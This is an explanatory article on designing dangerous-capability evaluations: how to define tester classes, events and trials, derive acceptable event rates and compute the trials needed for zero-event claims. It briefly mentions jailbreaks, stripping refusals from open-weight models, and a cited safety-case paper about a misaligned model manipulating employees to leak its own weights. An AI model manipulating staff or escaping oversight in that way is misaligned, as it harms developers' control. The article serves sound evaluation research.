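# Designing experiments to show that a class of people cannot elicit a capability from an AI model

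## Defining the testers, the event and the trial

Developers and government institutes test AI models before and after release for dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone break into a computer network or plan a chemical attack. Much of this work is elicitation, which means getting a trained model to show an ability that a plain question may not bring out. A success shows that the model can do the task, at least under those conditions, but it is harder to draw a conclusion from a failure. The evaluator (the person or organisation running the test) often wants to conclude from repeated failures that a whole group of people, such as novices, cannot get the model to do the dangerous task.

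If ten people each try for a day and all fail, that is very weak evidence that people like them cannot succeed. If one in ten people in this group could succeed, ten picked at random would still all fail about 35 percent of the time. Even if one in five could succeed, all ten would fail about one time in nine. In medicine, Hanley and Lippman-Hand warned in 1983 that seeing zero events does not justify concluding that the risk is zero, and *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) repeats the warning for clinical trials and for the monitoring of products already on sale.

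### Turning "cannot" into a rate

No experiment can prove that a class of people cannot elicit a capability, because however many have failed, the next may succeed. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canada's House of Commons that current tests can show an AI system to be dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, argues that negative results are still informative about a specific set of propositions, and that an evaluator can compute which ones. The two positions are compatible if the evaluator makes a claim about how often elicitation happens. With enough trials, an evaluator can show that it happens less often than some stated rate.

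Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026), formulate this as a one-sided hypothesis test. The evaluator fixes a threshold rate, runs *n* independent trials, counts *k* successes, and tests whether those numbers justify concluding that the true rate is below the threshold. The test is one-sided because only a rate that is too high counts against the claim. When they applied it to published evaluations, they found that several widely cited negative findings were underpowered at the thresholds implied by the accompanying policy claims, meaning that the experiments had a poor chance of detecting the rates those claims ruled out.

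The acceptable event rate, *p\**, is the threshold at or above which the claim counts as false. As an illustration, *p\** could be one in a thousand and the detection power 90 percent, meaning that the experiment has a 90 percent chance of rejecting the claim if the true rate is exactly one in a thousand. Neither figure is a standard. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026), for example, recommends at least 95 percent power for studies of harmful uplift, the rise in people's success rate caused by access to a model, because overlooking a dangerous model is worse than a false alarm. The number of trials can be calculated from the threshold and the power, but the evaluator has to specify which event rate the calculation is about.

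An event rate needs a detailed definition because it depends on the test as well as the model. As Kaur points out, the same model can produce different rates depending on how testers try to elicit the capability, what the scoring counts as harm, which threat the test represents and how the evaluator draws the sample.

One claim narrow enough to specify fully is that adults without security training, given eight hours and a chat interface, solve one fixed capture-the-flag exercise in fewer than one in a thousand efforts. A capture-the-flag exercise is a computer security training puzzle in which the player attacks a deliberately vulnerable system to recover a hidden piece of text, the flag. One workable specification follows.

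| Choice | Running example |
|---|---|
| Class of testers | Adults who use a computer most days; no security course, no security job, no earlier capture-the-flag exercise |
| Recruitment | Random draw from a general panel of adults, then a screening questionnaire |
| Time | Eight working hours on one day |
| Help | Open web search; no contact with other people |
| Money | A fixed fee, a prize for the flag, free software only |
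| Model access | Chat window; the model cannot run code itself |
| Model | One dated version from one provider, safeguards on |
| Event | The exact flag text, submitted before the eight hours end |
| Trial | One person's whole effort, from a fresh start |

Every line is debatable. Writing the lines down matters because a different choice on any of them gives a different experiment, with a different true rate.

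### Who is in the class

What people can get a model to do depends partly on the techniques they use. In July 2025 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models for the British government, described its own practice in *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*. The techniques it lists include prompting the model to plan or to break a task into parts, giving it tools such as a command line, generating many answers and keeping the best, having several copies of a model criticise one another's work, and using scaffolds (software that takes the model through repeated steps). AISI cites research estimating that such techniques improve performance about as much as five to twenty times more training compute would.

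The protocol is a checklist for AISI's teams. It covers experimental design, including a baseline, a stated type of analysis, a pilot study and precautions against leaking test data. It also covers reporting negative results along with positive ones, and includes advice on writing prompts and building scaffolds, some of which AISI still regards as evolving norms. The post doesn't specify an event rate or statistical power for any of this. Its most useful passage for a claim about a class of people is about malicious actors. AISI notes that they differ in their technical ability to apply elicitation techniques, their subject expertise to write effective prompts and assess the outputs, and their access to the computing resources that multi-agent methods need. Subject expertise is easy to underrate. A novice who receives a broken exploit often cannot tell it from a working one, and may lose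 two of the eight hours finding out.

Much advice on elicitation aims to find the most that a model can do. METR (2024), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, told evaluators to use the highest-performing version they had, and to separate "spurious" bottlenecks, which are easy to fix and don't reflect real capability, from failures with no obvious fix. This is the right approach when the claim is about the model. When the claim is about novices, the fix has to be obvious to a novice. If a model stalls on a wrong file path, a security engineer can correct it in five seconds, but somebody who has never opened a terminal may be stuck for the rest of the day. An evaluator who repairs the path has therefore tested a more skilled class than the one in the claim.

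More recent guidance allows both aims. In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of ten governments and blocs, defined elicitation as unlocking or enhancing a trained model's abilities to measure them "at a level relevant to the evaluation objective" (*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*). For a claim about a class of people, the relevant level is whatever that class can reach. Developers accept this principle more readily than they explain it in detail. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), an assessment of developers' published safety policies, quotes one policy that says elicitation resources should match those of the actors in the threat model. The assessors gave the developer 75 percent on this point and wanted more detail on what resources it assumed those actors to have.

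Zhang, in work that began as a master's project at Tsinghua University, supplies such detail by describing an actor with six attributes: technical sophistication, prior domain knowledge, organisational capacity, operational infrastructure, financial capacity and time horizon. Evaluators would settle all six before the experiment, much as medical researchers file an analysis plan before a trial. The running example sets most of them low (a lone person, an ordinary computer, no budget, one day), but some classes that matter rate much higher. Zhang notes that after extensive evaluations Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would assist "moderately-resourced state programs" with weapons of mass destruction. A negative result from hobbyists would not have helped to rule that out.

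A class of testers also needs a minimum level of knowledge or skill. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, define non-experts for a study of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons planning by a floor and a ceiling. In chemistry, the floor is one completed college-level course in the subject or a related one, and the ceiling is an undergraduate major or minor still in progress, or equivalent experience. For biology, they exclude courses in anatomy, nutrition and ecology, which would let in people with a biology credit but no microbiology. The nuclear class has no floor and a ceiling of two courses. Evaluators readily set a ceiling, since an expert in the sample would undermine a claim about novices, but the floor matters as much. If half of the testers struggle to install a program,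 zero events are easy to obtain, and the claim holds only for a group that was not a concern in the first place.

The testers must also be drawn from the class by a process that does not filter out the people who would succeed. Kaur proves for prompts that a clean result on inputs from a test distribution *Q* bounds the event rate under *Q*, but puts no upper bound on the rate under the deployment distribution *P* without an assumption that links the two. The same argument applies to people, and it matters a lot when rates are low. Suppose that two in every thousand adults without security training are stubborn tinkerers who would find the flag, and that tinkerers do not join survey panels. The rate on the panel is then zero, while the rate in the class is twice the acceptable rate, and adding more panel members would not reveal the difference. An evaluator can reduce this risk, for example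 by recruiting through several channels and offering a prize large enough to attract determined people. The rest has to be assumed, and the written claim should state that assumption.

### Conditions and model version

Eight hours spread over two weeks gives testers more than eight hours in one day, because they can sleep on the problem and read about it between sessions. A tester who gets help from a relative who works in IT no longer represents the class. Whether to allow web search is harder to decide. It lets testers solve the exercise without the model, so an evaluator needs a comparison group to work out what the model contributed. But banning it makes the class unrealistically weak, because novices copy from other people. Anyone who can paste an expert's published prompt gains some of that expert's skill. If web search is allowed, the result applies only to the time of the trial, since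 the material available to copy changes from month to month.

The model also needs a careful definition. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science tells evaluators to record the model version, the provider, the inference settings, and whether safeguards were on or off and why. The provider matters because two companies can serve the same underlying model with materially different capabilities, for instance if one has quantised it (stored its weights at lower precision to save memory) or shortened the amount of text it can take in. The guidance adds that the number of attempts affects the result when a test counts a task as solved if any attempt succeeds. It covers automated evaluation and expressly excludes human uplift studies, but its advice on record-keeping applies regardless of who types the prompts.

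Whether the safeguards are on determines what the experiment measures. With them on, a tester may fail because the model refuses, so a negative result applies only to the product in its current configuration. The result may no longer hold if the developer relaxes a filter or someone circulates a way around one. With safeguards off, the result describes what the class can elicit from the model's underlying abilities, and a later jailbreak doesn't invalidate it. Testing with safeguards on has little value for open-weight models, whose files anyone can download. As Zhang points out, users can disable the filters and train away the refusals. A novice may lack the skill to do this but can download a copy from which someone else has already removed the safeguards.

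### What counts as an event

Capture-the-flag exercises are useful because the event is clearly defined. AISI (2024) explained in its May update on advanced AI evaluations that software can grade these exercises automatically, because the solution is a specific text that is the same every time. AISI also had experts write ten private challenges to be certain that none were in the models' training data. Private exercises also protect a study with human testers, who could otherwise find a write-up of the solution through a web search and produce events that have nothing to do with the model.

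Even with the specification above, evaluators need to decide in advance how to count some cases. Suppose one tester recovers the password that guards the flag but runs out of time, another submits the flag three minutes late, and a third finds it in a backup file that the evaluators forgot to delete. An evaluator who rules on these cases afterwards, knowing that there were no other events, is choosing the result. The specification counts only the exact text submitted before the deadline, so the first two are failures. The backup file is a flaw in the exercise, and evaluators should specify in advance whether they will count such a trial as an event or discard it and run a replacement. Counting it is stricter because it can only weaken the claim.

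Most dangerous capabilities have no clear yes-or-no marker of success. A plan for making a toxic agent, for example, is better or worse by degrees, so someone has to grade it. Gupta and colleagues had subject experts, who did not know which group a plan came from, rate each step for accuracy and completeness on an eleven-point scale and estimate the step's chance of success as a percentage. Such scores are well suited to comparing group averages. To count events, an evaluator has to pick a cut-off, such as an estimated chance of at least 50 percent on every step, and the event rate depends on that choice. Kaur likewise observes that a stricter judge, who flags borderline outputs, produces a higher harm rate from the same model.

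The grading guide therefore has to define a relevant success. AISI's *Early insights from developing question answer evaluations for frontier AI* describes revising each question together with its grading guidance, typically over two or three rounds, until only correct answers that matter for the threat model earn a mark. A guide that is too loose counts harmless textbook knowledge as success, while one that is too strict can reject a dangerous answer because it took an unexpected route. The second error makes a negative claim look better supported than it is. If a language model does the grading, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends checking its grades against human judgements on a representative sample.

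Under the same guidance, evaluators should adjust prompts and settings on one set of items and report results on another that they have not looked at. This rule applies to testers too. People who help debug the exercise, interface or instructions belong to the pilot, and their failures do not count towards the total.

### What counts as one trial

A trial is one independent run of the whole procedure from a fresh start. Evaluators can define that run as a single prompt and reply, which suits a fixed list of questions, or as a session, which is one conversation that starts blank and in which each message builds on the earlier ones. They can also define it as everything one person does in the time allowed, perhaps thirty sessions in a day, or as a campaign, in which an expert, a team or an automated attacker makes a sustained effort and adapts along the way.

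These units are not interchangeable, and counting the smallest one as a trial overstates the evidence. In Kaur's example, an expert who sends a hundred probes, each shaped by the reply to the last, has run one trial. The probes are not independent, since a wrong idea at probe five may still influence probe eighty, and they are not draws from the same distribution, since the expert is learning. An independent replication means starting again with a different operator or seed and nothing carried over. Counting adaptive probes as separate trials is, according to Kaur, the most likely way to misuse the statistics in the evaluator's favour. Zero events in a hundred independent trials are compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with a true rate of up to about 3 percent, whereas zero events in one trial are compatible with a rate of up to 95 percent.

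The expert's unsuccessful day is still evidence about the model. Kaur gives the example of a campaign that succeeds against nine in ten models with elevated risk and one in ten with acceptable risk. If such a campaign fails once, the odds that the model has elevated risk fall by a factor of nine. A fixed list of prompts would need about 4,400 answers, all harmless, to reduce the odds as much, if the task were to distinguish a harm rate of one in a thousand from a rate half as high. However, one expert's failure provides no information about how performance varies across a class of novices.

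Published results use different units. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) collects zero or near-zero findings from several developers. The OpenAI figure counts repeated runs of one task. Anthropic's denominator is the number of challenge tasks, each scored as Pass@30, which counts a task as solved if any of thirty attempts solves it. In a report on Google's Gemini, a challenge counts as solved if at least one of *N* attempts succeeds, with *N* between 5 and 30 depending on the challenge's complexity. The three zeros therefore measure different quantities. If attempts were independent and each succeeded 1 percent of the time, a task scored on thirty attempts would count as solved 26 percent of the time.

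Anthropic's evaluation of Claude 2, a long-obsolete model released in 2023, involved two units, the prompt and the response. *Claude 2*, the launch announcement, said that in an internal test on a large set of harmful prompts the model was twice as good as Claude 1.3 at giving harmless responses, but that ratio is not enough to calculate a rate. According to Kaur, the model card reported that 4 of 328 held-out prompts drew a response more harmful than a fixed refusal. That is 1.2 percent of prompts, with an exact 95 percent interval from 0.33 to 3.09 percent. But Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and the card did not give the number of harmful responses. If a prompt was counted when at least one of its five responses was harmful, there were between 4 and 20 harmful responses, a rate of 0.24 to 1.2 percent per response. A deployment claim needs the rate per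 response, because users receive responses, and that rate can't be calculated from the published figures.

In the running example, the unit is the person, because a novice's thirty chats over eight hours share the same misunderstandings, and by the afternoon the tester has learned things about the exercise that they didn't know in the morning.

### The rate per attempt and the share of people

The phrase "people like them cannot do it" can mean that fewer than one in a thousand attempts by members of the class succeed, or that fewer than one in a thousand members are able to succeed at all. Evaluators conflate these two claims, which can differ greatly.

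Let θ be a person's chance of success on one attempt. The success rate per attempt is the average of θ over the class. The share of people who succeed at least once in *m* independent attempts is the average of 1 − (1 − θ)^*m*. Suppose there are two classes of a million people each. In the first, everyone has a one-in-a-thousand chance of succeeding by luck on each attempt. In the second, a thousand people succeed every time and the rest never do. Both classes have a success rate of one in a thousand per attempt, but if everyone makes a hundred attempts, about 95,000 people in the first class succeed at least once, compared with 1,000 in the second.

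The claim an evaluator needs depends on the threat. If an attacker gets one try before somebody notices, the relevant measure is the success rate per attempt. If attackers can retry in private for as long as they like, the share of people who can succeed matters more. "Able to succeed at all" then needs a stated budget of attempts or hours, because everyone in the first class eventually succeeds. Gupta and colleagues use the share of people in one of their criteria, which is whether a model's help leads to success "across users with a given frequency", but their definition doesn't specify the frequency.

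If each person makes one effort, as in the running example, the evaluator can estimate the chance that a randomly drawn member of the class succeeds in a single eight-hour effort. The evaluator cannot distinguish the two imaginary classes this way, because both produce the same results when everybody tries once. Having the same testers repeat the exercise would not solve this, since it is no longer new to them. A claim about who could succeed given a month needs a longer trial or a set of equivalent exercises.

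Repeated attempts by a few people have the opposite weakness, which is more serious the more alike one person's attempts are. In the second class, where only one person in a thousand has any ability, a panel of twenty testers would include no capable person 98 percent of the time. That chance would stay the same even if each tester made fifty fresh attempts, for a thousand in total.

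## Choosing the acceptable event rate

The threshold of one in a thousand in the running example is a placeholder. A real threshold has to be based on the harm that successful elicitation could cause, and that harm depends on how often people outside the experiment will try. At a rate of one in a thousand, ten attempts would probably produce no successes, but a million would produce about a thousand.

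### From tolerable harm to a rate

The calculation starts with the number of events that would be tolerable over some period, such as the first year after release. The expected number of events is the number of people in the class (*N*), times the share of them who try (*f*), times the attempts each of them makes (*m*), times the event rate (*p*):

expected events = *N* × *f* × *m* × *p*

Suppose the class has 50,000 members, 2 percent of them try, and each of those makes five attempts, for a total of 5,000. If the event rate is one per thousand attempts, the evaluator should expect five events. The chance of at least one event in *k* independent attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, where *p* is the event rate per attempt. With 5,000 attempts, this comes to 99.3 percent. So even if an experiment proved that the rate was just under one in a thousand, at least one event across the class would still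 be almost certain.

The evaluator finds *p\** by dividing the tolerable number of expected events in the year by *k*. If 0.1 expected events is tolerable, *p\** is 0.1 divided by 5,000, or 2 in 100,000, and the chance of at least one event in the year is 9.5 percent. To cap that chance directly at *c*, the evaluator can instead use *p\** = 1 − (1 − *c*)^(1/*k*). A cap of 5 percent gives about 1 in 100,000, and a cap of 1 percent gives about 2 in a million.

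An attempt in this calculation has to be the same unit as a trial in the experiment. In the running example, both are eight-hour efforts. An evaluator who instead measured the rate per chat and multiplied it by the number of efforts would get an answer about thirty times too low for people who start thirty chats in a day.

The formula for the chance of at least one event assumes that attempts are independent, though the expected number of events doesn't depend on this. If one person in a thousand in the class succeeds every time and everyone else always fails, a thousand attackers still produce five expected events. But the chance of at least one is 63 percent instead of 99.3 percent, because the successes all come from the same rare people. Assuming independence overstates the danger here, which is safer than understating it.

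Self-selection is more worrying, because the rate that matters is the rate among those who try, and people who will give up several days to attack a network are probably better at it than the average member of the class. If they succeed three times as often as randomly recruited testers, the threshold for the testers has to be a third of what it would otherwise be.

### What moves the answer

The table varies one part of the example at a time. "Harmful events" are successes that cause real damage. In the first row, all successes are harmful events.

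| Assumption | Attempts | Events that lead to harm | Tolerable harmful events | *p\** per 100,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example above | 5,000 | 100% | 0.1 | 2 |
| Each event ten times as harmful | 5,000 | 100% | 0.01 | 0.2 |
| Later barriers stop 95% | 5,000 | 5% | 0.1 | 40 |
| Few attackers: 0.2% try, once each | 100 | 100% | 0.1 | 100 |
| Many attackers: 10% try, 20 times each | 100,000 | 100% | 0.1 | 0.1 |

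The tolerable number of events depends on how severe each one is. Suppose a regulator will accept one expected death a year from this source. The tolerable number is 0.1 events a year if each event kills ten people, but 0.01 if each kills a hundred, which lowers *p\** tenfold. Someone who thinks one disaster with a hundred deaths is worse than ten accidents with ten deaths each would set *p\** lower still.

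Later barriers raise the acceptable rate instead. Getting a usable answer from a model is usually an early step. xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025), the safety policy of the company that develops Grok, describes making a biological weapon as a cycle of ideation, design, building and testing. A person with a good design still has to build and test it. If only one in twenty people who elicit the capability can complete the remaining steps, *p\** rises twentyfold, to 4 in 10,000.

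The one-in-twenty estimate is easy to get wrong. Someone persistent enough to get the answer out of the model is likely to be persistent in the laboratory too, so assuming they fail as often as amateurs in general would understate the risk. The model may also help with the later steps, in which case an estimate based on how often amateurs failed before such models existed would overstate the remaining difficulty.

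The number of attempts is usually the least certain input, and the most likely value is the wrong one to use. Suppose the evaluator thinks there will probably be 5,000 attempts, but gives a 10 percent chance to 500,000, perhaps because a news story could prompt a wave of imitators. The average is then 54,500 attempts, and keeping the expected number of events at 0.1 requires a *p\** of 1.8 in a million, about eleven times stricter than the 2 in 100,000 that would suffice for 5,000 attempts. The chance of at least one event is less sensitive. If *p\** stays at 2 in 100,000, that chance rises only from 9.5 to 19 percent, because most of the additional events occur in the scenario with 500,000 attempts, where at least one event is already nearly certain. The expected number is the better measure if every success does separate damage, as with fraud. The chance of at least one event is better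 if the first success would be a catastrophe, or if the person would publish the method for everyone to copy.

The acceptable event rate also depends on how long people can keep trying to elicit the capability. A year may be a reasonable period for a hosted model, because the developer can withdraw it, but nobody can recall an open-weight model, so attempts on it accumulate for as long as anyone keeps a copy.

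Severity can also affect how strong the evidence has to be. In Kaur's calculation, if releasing an unsafe model is *L* times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and the odds of elevated risk before the experiment are *O*, the evaluator should recommend release only when the result divides those odds by at least *L* × *O*. A regulator who considers an unsafe release a hundred times as bad as a delay, and who starts from even odds, needs a result that divides the odds by a hundred. The calculation takes the event rates that define "elevated" and "acceptable" risk as given, so it doesn't replace the derivation of *p\**. An evaluator who has already lowered *p\** because the harm is severe, and then demands stronger evidence for the same reason, has added a safety margin. That can be sensible, but the evaluator should state it in the plan so that readers know how cautious the final claim is.

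### Rates that others have set

Few papers publish a threshold, and fewer give reasons for it. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (Dassanayake, Demetroudi et al., 2025) gives one close to the running example, as part of a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use). The paper considers a model that works inside the company that developed it and tries to manipulate employees, for example into leaking its weights (its numerical parameters). The developer can claim that the model is unable to do this if tests on human participants show that its success rate is below a threshold fixed in advance. The paper's example threshold is 99 percent confidence that the rate is below 0.1 percent on each task.

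The paper offers the 0.1 percent threshold only as an illustration and doesn't derive it. Its earlier example of an overall risk limit is a chance of at most one in a million per year that the model exfiltrates its own weights. If one successful manipulation were enough for the weights to leak, a single attempt every thousand years, at a success rate of 0.1 percent, would reach that limit. A model in daily contact with staff could make many attempts in a week. Either other parts of the safety case, such as monitoring, have to provide most of the protection, or the threshold has to be much lower.

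The AI developer xAI published a number in August 2025, when it made deployment conditional on a model answering fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries on an internal biology and chemistry benchmark built with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. xAI repeated the criterion that December in its *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025). Neither document gives a reason for choosing 1 in 20. The rate applies to single queries, so rewording a refused query could greatly improve someone's chance of getting an answer. If each rewording had an independent 5 percent chance of getting through, someone who tried twenty would have a 64 percent chance of getting at least one answer. One answer is far from enough to produce a weapon, and later barriers might justify a high rate, but xAI doesn't make that argument.

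Both documents also define how bad a catastrophe has to be. The August version refers to more than a hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage. The December version uses the definition in California's frontier AI law, which is death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The derivation needs both a severity like this and a tolerable frequency for such incidents, but xAI and the California definition describe the frequency only with adjectives ("non-trivial" and "material" risk).

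This gap is common in the industry. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* assessed twelve developers' policies in December 2025 and found that none expressed its risk tolerance as a probability combined with a severity, or documented how it had set one. OpenAI defined severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but did not say what probability of such harm would be acceptable. The assessment also reported that no developer had a measurable limit for its safeguards, such as a jailbreak success rate below 1 percent, which seems inconsistent with xAI's 1 in 20. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes the usual substitute, a capability threshold, which is a level of performance that triggers extra precautions. Such thresholds stand in for risk without expressing likelihood or severity, and they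 often neglect outside factors such as the threat landscape. In the terms used here, they leave out *N*, *f* and *m*.

### Child-resistant packaging

Since the 1970s, American regulators have tested whether one class of people, children under five, can open containers of medicine or household chemicals. eCFR's *Poison Prevention Packaging* (part of the online edition of US federal regulations) requires packaging that is "significantly difficult" for such children to open within a reasonable time. It states explicitly that the packaging need not stop every such child.

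The *Special Packaging PPPA FAQs* from the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), the responsible regulator, summarise the pass standard. At least 85 percent of the children tested must fail to open the package in the first five minutes. The tester then demonstrates how to open it, and at least 80 percent must fail over the full ten minutes. The acceptable event rate is therefore 15 percent for children working it out alone and 20 percent overall.

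The regulation defines the class and the event in unusual detail. The children are between 42 and 51 months old, in fixed proportions by age, and at most 10 of each group of 50 may come from any one site. For packs of individually sealed doses, the event is a child getting access to more than eight doses or to the number that could seriously harm a 25-pound child, whichever is lower. Few AI evaluations tie the event to the harm in this way.

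The packaging test requires much less confidence than the proposals for AI. Testing proceeds in stages with up to 200 children. At 200, a package passes if no more than 30 children open it in the first five minutes and no more than 40 in the full ten. Those limits are exactly 15 and 20 percent of the children, with no margin for sampling error. A package with a true five-minute rate of exactly 15 percent would meet the five-minute limit on a single panel of 200 slightly more than half the time. An evaluator who wants 90 percent detection power at *p\** would have to set a much stricter limit.

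The rules direct the Commission to weigh data on accidental ingestion against what is reasonable and feasible for manufacturers, and at least 90 percent of the older adults tested must be able to use the same package. As far as the rules show, the 15 percent figure did not come from a calculation of how many poisonings are tolerable. A high event rate makes sense in this setting because a locked cupboard or an attentive parent may stop a child who gets past the cap, and young children do not research better methods between attempts. But for the thousand attackers in the example above, a 15 percent rate would mean about 150 successes in the first round of attempts.

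### Whether a number is worth stating

Critics of numerical thresholds can point to the table above, where changing only the number of attempts, within a range that is hard to rule out, moved *p\** from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in a million. The damage per event may be just as uncertain. Kaur calls population base rates for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harms contested and largely unmeasured. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026) describes the probabilities of particular loss-of-control scenarios as difficult to predict directly. A threshold built on guesses can look rigorous and get more trust than it deserves. It is also easy to manipulate. A developer that can run only enough trials to test a rate of 1 in 1,000 can assume a hundred attempts a year and arrive at that threshold.

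The usual reply is that a stated rate can at least be challenged. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a developer that states no tolerance still sets one implicitly through its choice of safeguards, and outsiders have trouble examining it. A stated tolerance also lets people see when a developer weakens its standards. xAI's policies illustrate both points. Anyone could work out what 1 in 20 means for a persistent user and object to it. The section on accepting risk in the June 2026 framework has no such figure. It refers to risk tiers, appropriate safety margins and an overall judgement on the evidence, and it is hard to think of a test result that would clearly violate those terms.

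The critics are right that the inputs are guesses, but a developer that releases a model without setting an acceptable event rate still accepts one. If it releases the model after all forty novices in its experiment fail, the event rate could, at 95 percent confidence, be as high as 7.2 percent, or 360 events in 5,000 attempts.

Still, stating an assumption doesn't justify it. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue that regulation should require developers to list the assumptions behind their evaluations, defend them, and submit the defence to outside experts, and that development should stop if the defence is inadequate. They think many common assumptions cannot currently pass this test. Under their rule, an evaluator who assumed 5,000 attempts without supporting the figure would expose the weakness, and the safety claim would fail.

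Evaluators can rely less on guesses if they reverse the calculation and report how many attempts a result would cover. If an experiment shows that the rate is below one in a thousand and 0.1 expected events is tolerable, the result covers a hundred attempts. A reader who knows nothing about statistics can judge whether there will be fewer than a hundred attempts. Evaluators can publish this figure alongside *p\** and the range of inputs they considered.

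### Who should choose

The evaluator is the wrong person to decide how much harm is acceptable. Expertise in testing gives no authority over that question, and an evaluator who knows what each trial costs will be strongly tempted to choose a higher threshold, which needs fewer trials. A threshold of 2 in 100,000, for example, would take more than 100,000 trials without a single event to reach 90 percent power.

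The developer has a commercial interest in a high *p\**, and it doesn't bear most of the harm if the number is wrong. But it has information that nobody else has, such as how many people use the model and how often its filters catch suspicious requests, so it should supply the estimates of *N*, *f* and *m*, with evidence that others can check. So far developers have mostly made the whole decision themselves. In the December 2025 review, almost all of them scored zero for seeking public input or outside expert guidance on their risk tolerance.

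How much harm to tolerate is a public decision, which suggests that a regulator or a legislature should make it. Under the packaging rules, for example, the Commission must consult a technical advisory committee before setting a standard, and must publish its findings and reasons. It may not prescribe particular package designs, so manufacturers can choose how to meet the rate.

Regulators can also set requirements before they have good data. In the Federal Register (1994), the US government's official journal, the Commission acknowledged that it had developed its existing requirements before child-resistant packaging was widely used, and so without the experience and test data that came later. It proposed changes in 1990 and amended the rules in 1995. By then the original requirements had been in force for about two decades, which gave manufacturers time to design to them and the Commission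 time to learn how they worked in practice. This precedent is weaker for AI if the first event could be a mass-casualty attack. Waiting for experience would then be unacceptable, so regulators would have to err on the strict side when setting the first acceptable rate.

Where no regulator has set a tolerance, the developer has to propose one, and the minimum safeguard is to set it in advance. Kaur recommends publicly registering the target rate and the decision criteria before any deployment decision, and having independent evaluators assess whether the design can support the claim. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* proposes that national AI safety institutes host a secure registry for such plans, with independent review of the methods before data collection begins. The entry should be dated before testing begins and contain *p\**, the tolerable number of events, and the assumed number of attempts.

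## Choosing the power and computing the number of trials

Once the evaluator has set *p\**, the simplest plan is to run *n* independent trials and reject the claim if any of them produces an event. At a true rate of *p*, a single trial has a 1 − *p* chance of ending without an event, so the chance that all *n* do is (1 − *p*)^*n*. If the true rate is exactly *p\**, the plan misses it with probability (1 − *p\**)^*n*. That probability must be no more than 1 − power, and solving for *n* gives

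*n* ≥ ln(1 − power) / ln(1 − *p\**)

where ln is the natural logarithm. In the running example, ln(0.1) is −2.3026 and ln(0.999) is −0.0010005. Dividing them gives 2,301.4, so the experiment needs 2,302 people, none of whom may find the flag.

| Acceptable event rate | 80% power | 90% power | 95% power | 99% power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 161 | 230 | 299 | 459 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,609 | 2,302 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
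| 1 in 10,000 | 16,094 | 23,025 | 29,956 | 46,050 |

If each person makes one eight-hour attempt, 2,302 trials add up to about nine years of full-time work. A threshold ten times stricter needs ten times as many people, but increasing the power takes fewer additional people. At a threshold of one in a thousand, each additional 693 people halve the chance of a miss. Doubling the number of people therefore lets an evaluator either halve *p\** or cut the chance of missing it from 10 percent to 1 percent.

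All of these figures assume independent trials, one per person.

### The upper bound after a clean result

The same equation gives the upper bound after the experiment. If *n* trials produced no events, the highest rate compatible with the data at a confidence of 1 − α is 1 − α^(1/*n*). At that rate, the probability of seeing no events in *n* trials is exactly α.

This is the zero-event case of the Clopper–Pearson bound, which dates from 1934 and uses exact binomial probabilities. After *k* events, the upper bound is the rate at which *k* or fewer events would have probability α. If one of the 2,302 testers finds the flag, the 90 percent upper bound rises from 1 in 1,000 to about 1.7 in 1,000, and the claim fails. The approximate interval in introductory textbooks doesn't work with zero events, because its margin is based on the observed rate and is zero when that rate is zero. *Safety evaluation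 and confidence intervals* (1997), an article in an emergency medicine journal, pointed out that such methods do not apply when a study has no adverse events, and that studies often left the interval out.

Hanley and Lippman-Hand's 1983 paper popularised the rule of three, an approximation that needs no calculator. The 95 percent upper bound after *n* clean trials is about 3/*n*, because ln(0.05) is almost exactly −3 and ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small. The bound is about 2.3/*n* for 90 percent confidence and 4.6/*n* for 99 percent.

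*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) applied the rule to published series of keyhole operations to remove the appendix or gallbladder. None of the series reported an injury to a major blood vessel that led to death or the loss of a limb. The upper bounds on the rate of such injuries still ranged from 4 to 120 per 1,000 operations, depending on the size of the series. The paper described one team's statement that keyhole surgery was "the method of choice" as premature or even irresponsible if it rested on a single study.

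The rule of three, 3/*n*, overstates the bound in small samples. With 20 trials it gives 15 percent, while the exact figure is 14 percent. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems Comments and Replies* (Browne and Eddings, 2002) proposes two alternatives. Browne's is 3/(*n* + 1.7), which is within about 1 percent of the exact value for three or more trials. Browne also misprints the exact formula, with 0.95 in place of 0.05. For 2,302 trials without a success, the misprinted formula would give a bound of about 2 in 100,000, but the true 95 percent bound is 1.3 in 1,000, nearly sixty times higher.

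Readers also need to know whether a bound is one-sided or two-sided. A University of York teaching note, *single event*, uses a probability of 0.025 because a two-sided 95 percent interval splits the 5 percent between its two ends. This changes the 3 in the rule of three to about 3.7. After 2,995 trials with no successes, the one-sided bound is 1.0 in 1,000 and the two-sided bound is 1.2 in 1,000, so only the one-sided bound meets a threshold of one in a thousand. The one-sided bound is the right one here because the claim sets only an upper limit on the success rate.

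### What 90 percent power means

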